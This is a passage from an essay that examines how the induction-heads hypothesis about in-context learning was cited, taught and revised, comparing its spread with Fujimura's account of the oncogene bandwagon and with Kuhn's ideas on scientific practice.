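| Marks and colleagues | 2025 | Certain heads are implicated in in-context learning | Makes only this weaker claim |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 2025 | The primary mechanism in large models | Calls this a hypothesis |
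| Sabry and Belz | September 2025 | Linked to few-shot pattern matching | Claims a link, not a cause |
| Muşat and colleagues | November 2025 | Particularly important for in-context learning | Describes a mechanism in two-layer models |
| Şahin and colleagues | 2025, revised 2026 | They drive the emergence of many kinds of in-context learning | Calls this a hypothesis |
| *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* | April 2026 | The primary mechanism in transformers | Presents this as the 2022 authors' argument |
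| *Not All Attention Is Equal* | August 2026 | A primary mechanism | None |
| *Agentic Large Language Models* | October 2026 | They appear as in-context learning sharply improves | Claims only that the two coincide |
| Barez and colleagues | November 2026 | They causally support in-context learning | Limits the ablation evidence to an attention-only model |

Four of the ten papers repeat the strong claim, though the two critical ones among those four call it a hypothesis. *Not All Attention Is Equal* is the clearest case of treating the hypothesis as fact. It presents the claim as supported by six lines of evidence and adds that the heads emerge at "precisely the same point" as the jump in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few snapshots of their full-scale models to be that precise.

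The remaining six make more modest claims, which the evidence mostly supports. But Sabry and Belz's glossary links the heads to few-shot learning, which is slightly different from what the 2022 paper measured, a difference in token loss.

A more common problem is omission, as none of these passages reports that Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence lower for large models than for small ones. Demidov and Goswami come close, since Demidov praises the 2022 paper for tabulating which models each argument applies to, but they leave out the ratings.

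Yin and Steinhardt err in the opposite direction when they write that the initial evidence came from a study of "small attention-only models (1-3 layers)". The 2022 study also included ablations in small models with MLPs and correlational evidence from large models. Leaving these out makes the disagreement look more like a matter of model size than it is. The omission barely weakens their argument, because they consider the choice of measure the most important reason for the disagreement.

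Ten texts cannot show how common these problems are in a literature this large, and Greenberg's conclusions depended on having the whole citation network. The search terms favoured texts that make the strong claim, yet only two of the six search results made it, which suggests that hardening of the kind Greenberg found happens but is not general.

### One example, used three times

The November 2026 review is the best evidence in the sample of how experts now use the result. Barez and colleagues return to induction heads in three case studies, one each on features, circuits and training. Each uses the same kind of example, a short sequence such as A B C A B that the model should continue with C. The review comes with notebooks for reproducing key findings from the methods it covers. This is close to what Kuhn meant by an exemplar, since readers learn the field's concepts by applying them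 to one familiar case.

According to the review's case study on features, researchers now often describe induction as a computation spread over many interacting features in several layers. On this view, an individual head may be only part of the mechanism.

In their case study on training, Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model depends on it. To find out whether the formation of the circuit produced the ability, researchers have to intervene in that formation, as Olsson and colleagues did with smeared keys. But Barez and colleagues also write that the smeared keys made the change come earlier in "deeper models", although the 2022 paper presented only a one-layer and a two-layer model.

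According to the case study on circuits, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but its core principle stays the same. The passage cites no test of this. None of the three case studies mentions function-vector heads, so a reader relying on them would not learn that these heads matter more than induction heads for many few-shot tasks.

The same review complains that interpretability lacks agreed standards and that researchers often report only favourable examples. It proposes judging each explanation in five ways:

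- whether it credits the right components
- how much of the behaviour it covers
- whether it holds up when irrelevant details change
- whether the components cause the behaviour
- whether it helps people understand the model

The case studies include no grade for induction heads on this scale. The review also cites a call by Lan and colleagues for a shared platform to track and audit claims across papers. Such a platform would allow a much better comparison than the one in the table.

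### Why some discoveries travel further

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura explained how a theory can spread because it comes with easy methods. From the late 1970s, many American cancer researchers took up the theory of oncogenes, cancer genes that develop from normal genes. The theory came with standard techniques for manipulating DNA. Fujimura called the combination a standardized package, because it gave laboratories with different interests a ready-made way to work on cancer.

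Most researchers cannot afford to retrain their staff and replace their equipment for an uncertain project. The package gave them what Fujimura called "doable" problems, which they could solve with the money, skills and time they had. Manuals known as cookbooks set out the procedures. Oncogene researchers also sent other laboratories their probes, which are pieces of DNA used to locate particular genes. One laboratory had so many requests that a technician worked on them full time until a non-profit supplier took over.

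The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987. By 1984, in Fujimura's account, researchers were joining oncogene research mainly because so many others had. That year, the journal *Science* described the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers as growing quickly but "still circumstantial". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues also called their evidence about induction heads circumstantial.

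Induction heads also came as a package of theory, tools and teaching materials. The theory linked a small circuit to one of the most striking abilities of language models. TransformerLens supplied the method, Nanda's toy models supplied the material, and the course notebooks gave step-by-step instructions, so a student with a free online notebook had a doable problem. The parallel is looser for money and careers, since no comparable funding figures exist for induction heads.

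If packaging matters, discoveries with good evidence but less convenient packaging should have spread less. Curve detectors are an example. The researchers who studied them tested individual neurons in more ways than Elhage and colleagues tested individual heads, and published in an interactive journal with a large readership. But curve detectors are found in an image classifier, so studying them teaches a newcomer little about a language model's attention heads. ARENA's compulsory interpretability exercises don't include them.

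Barez and colleagues credit the *Distill* work on image models, including the Circuits programme, with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability, and mention induction heads among the later extensions to language. The *Distill* programme has the better claim to be foundational if judged by the research that came out of it, even though beginners are more likely to start with induction heads.

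Function-vector heads differ in another way. The causal evidence that they matter for few-shot tasks is stronger than the evidence for induction heads, but they are harder to find. A beginner can compute induction scores from random tokens, and each run of the model gives a score for every head at once. For function-vector scores, Yin and Steinhardt used 37 tasks with 100 prompts each, and every prompt contained ten worked examples. They had to replace the output of one head at a time. In GPT-2 small, with its 144 heads, that comes to:

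37 × 100 × 144 = 532,800 runs

The induction scores came from 1,000 runs per model. A beginner could use fewer tasks and prompts, but would still need suitable examples, shuffled versions of them and a separate intervention for each head.

These differences fit Fujimura's account, but this is the weakest of the four tests because the three discoveries differ in too many respects. Induction heads came with a bold claim about language models just as interest in those models was growing, while function-vector heads were described only in 2023, when the introductory exercise was already in place. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of easy tools from the effects of timing, subject and ambition.

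### What changed after 2025?

If the larger hypothesis owed its standing only to evidence, writers should have become more cautious after the 2025 results, and specialists did. Şahin and colleagues report that other heads are causally more important for various kinds of in-context learning. They also use the name "token-loss difference", which Yin and Steinhardt had recommended because the older name, "in-context learning score", made the measure easy to confuse with few-shot accuracy. Chen, Luo and Pan still used the older name in 2026.

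Texts that draw on the result for other purposes have changed less. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* says that Crosbie and Shutova corroborated the 2022 finding, but the same passage does not mention Yin and Steinhardt's evidence that part of that result may come from a subset of induction heads that also behave like function-vector heads. The omission resembles the bias that Greenberg described, though it may be an oversight. The passage is otherwise balanced, presenting induction heads as one of several proposed explanations for in-context learning.

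Teaching has hardly changed, and the 2025 results gave teachers little reason to change the exercise itself, which asks learners to find a circuit in a small model. But the results concern what the heads contribute in larger models, so teachers would have good reason to change what they tell learners about why the circuit matters.

Kuhn argued that scientists give up an established theory only when they have another to replace it. Function-vector heads offer an alternative explanation of few-shot learning, and specialists have begun to adopt it. But as a first exercise, induction heads have no obvious replacement that is as easy to find and check.

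Kuhn thought scientists could reasonably keep working with a theory that has known faults. For 60 years after Newton's calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee, its closest point to the earth, was only half of what astronomers observed. Few took proposals to change Newton's law of gravity seriously, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. Researchers who kept the two-head circuit after the scrubbing results may be showing the same sensible patience. This argument is weaker for the larger hypothesis, because it never had a record of success like that of Newton's law.

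The response to the 2025 results is moderately good evidence that the claim has kept its reputation despite losing part of its support. But reviews and textbooks usually lag behind research, and a year or so is a short time for a correction to reach other fields.

### When adoption is evidence

Adoption can also provide evidence for the result, because every search for induction heads in a model that nobody has examined could fail. Researchers have found them in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and other families. If the heads had been peculiar to Anthropic's models or a lucky outcome of one training run, outsiders would probably have noticed by now. Few results in the field have been tested so many times, because the test is so easy to run.

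An easy method does not make a finding less reliable. Fujimura quotes the biologist Walter Gilbert, who gave a new DNA-sequencing technique to a student with no experience of sequencing. In seven months the student sequenced about 1,000 bases of a gene, checking one strand of the DNA against the other, and the sequence was correct. The technique let a newcomer learn to do what few people could do before.

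When thousands of learners run ARENA's notebook on the same two-layer model, they confirm that the notebook works, but they add little evidence about induction heads because they examine the same weights and usually know which heads to expect. Searching for induction heads in a new family of models gives much stronger evidence. The standard exercise also measures only attention, copying and the loss on repeated tokens, so repeating it doesn't show whether a large model needs induction heads for a task such as naming a capital city.

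Shared tools have helped with that question as well. Like Yin and Steinhardt, Şahin and colleagues took their induction score from TransformerLens, and they used it to check that their training method had produced fewer and weaker induction heads. Both teams released their code, and Şahin and colleagues also released their trained models. The field's use of tools that make the result so easy to challenge suggests that it did not adopt the result out of loyalty alone.

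The critics used the induction score because it was convenient, but in doing so they also accepted its assumptions. Fujimura described the oncogene probes as "black boxes" because their makers had designed them around specific hypotheses about cancer. The induction score similarly assumes that exact repetition of random tokens is the right way to recognise induction heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* avoids this limit by using a separate test for heads that copy whole words.
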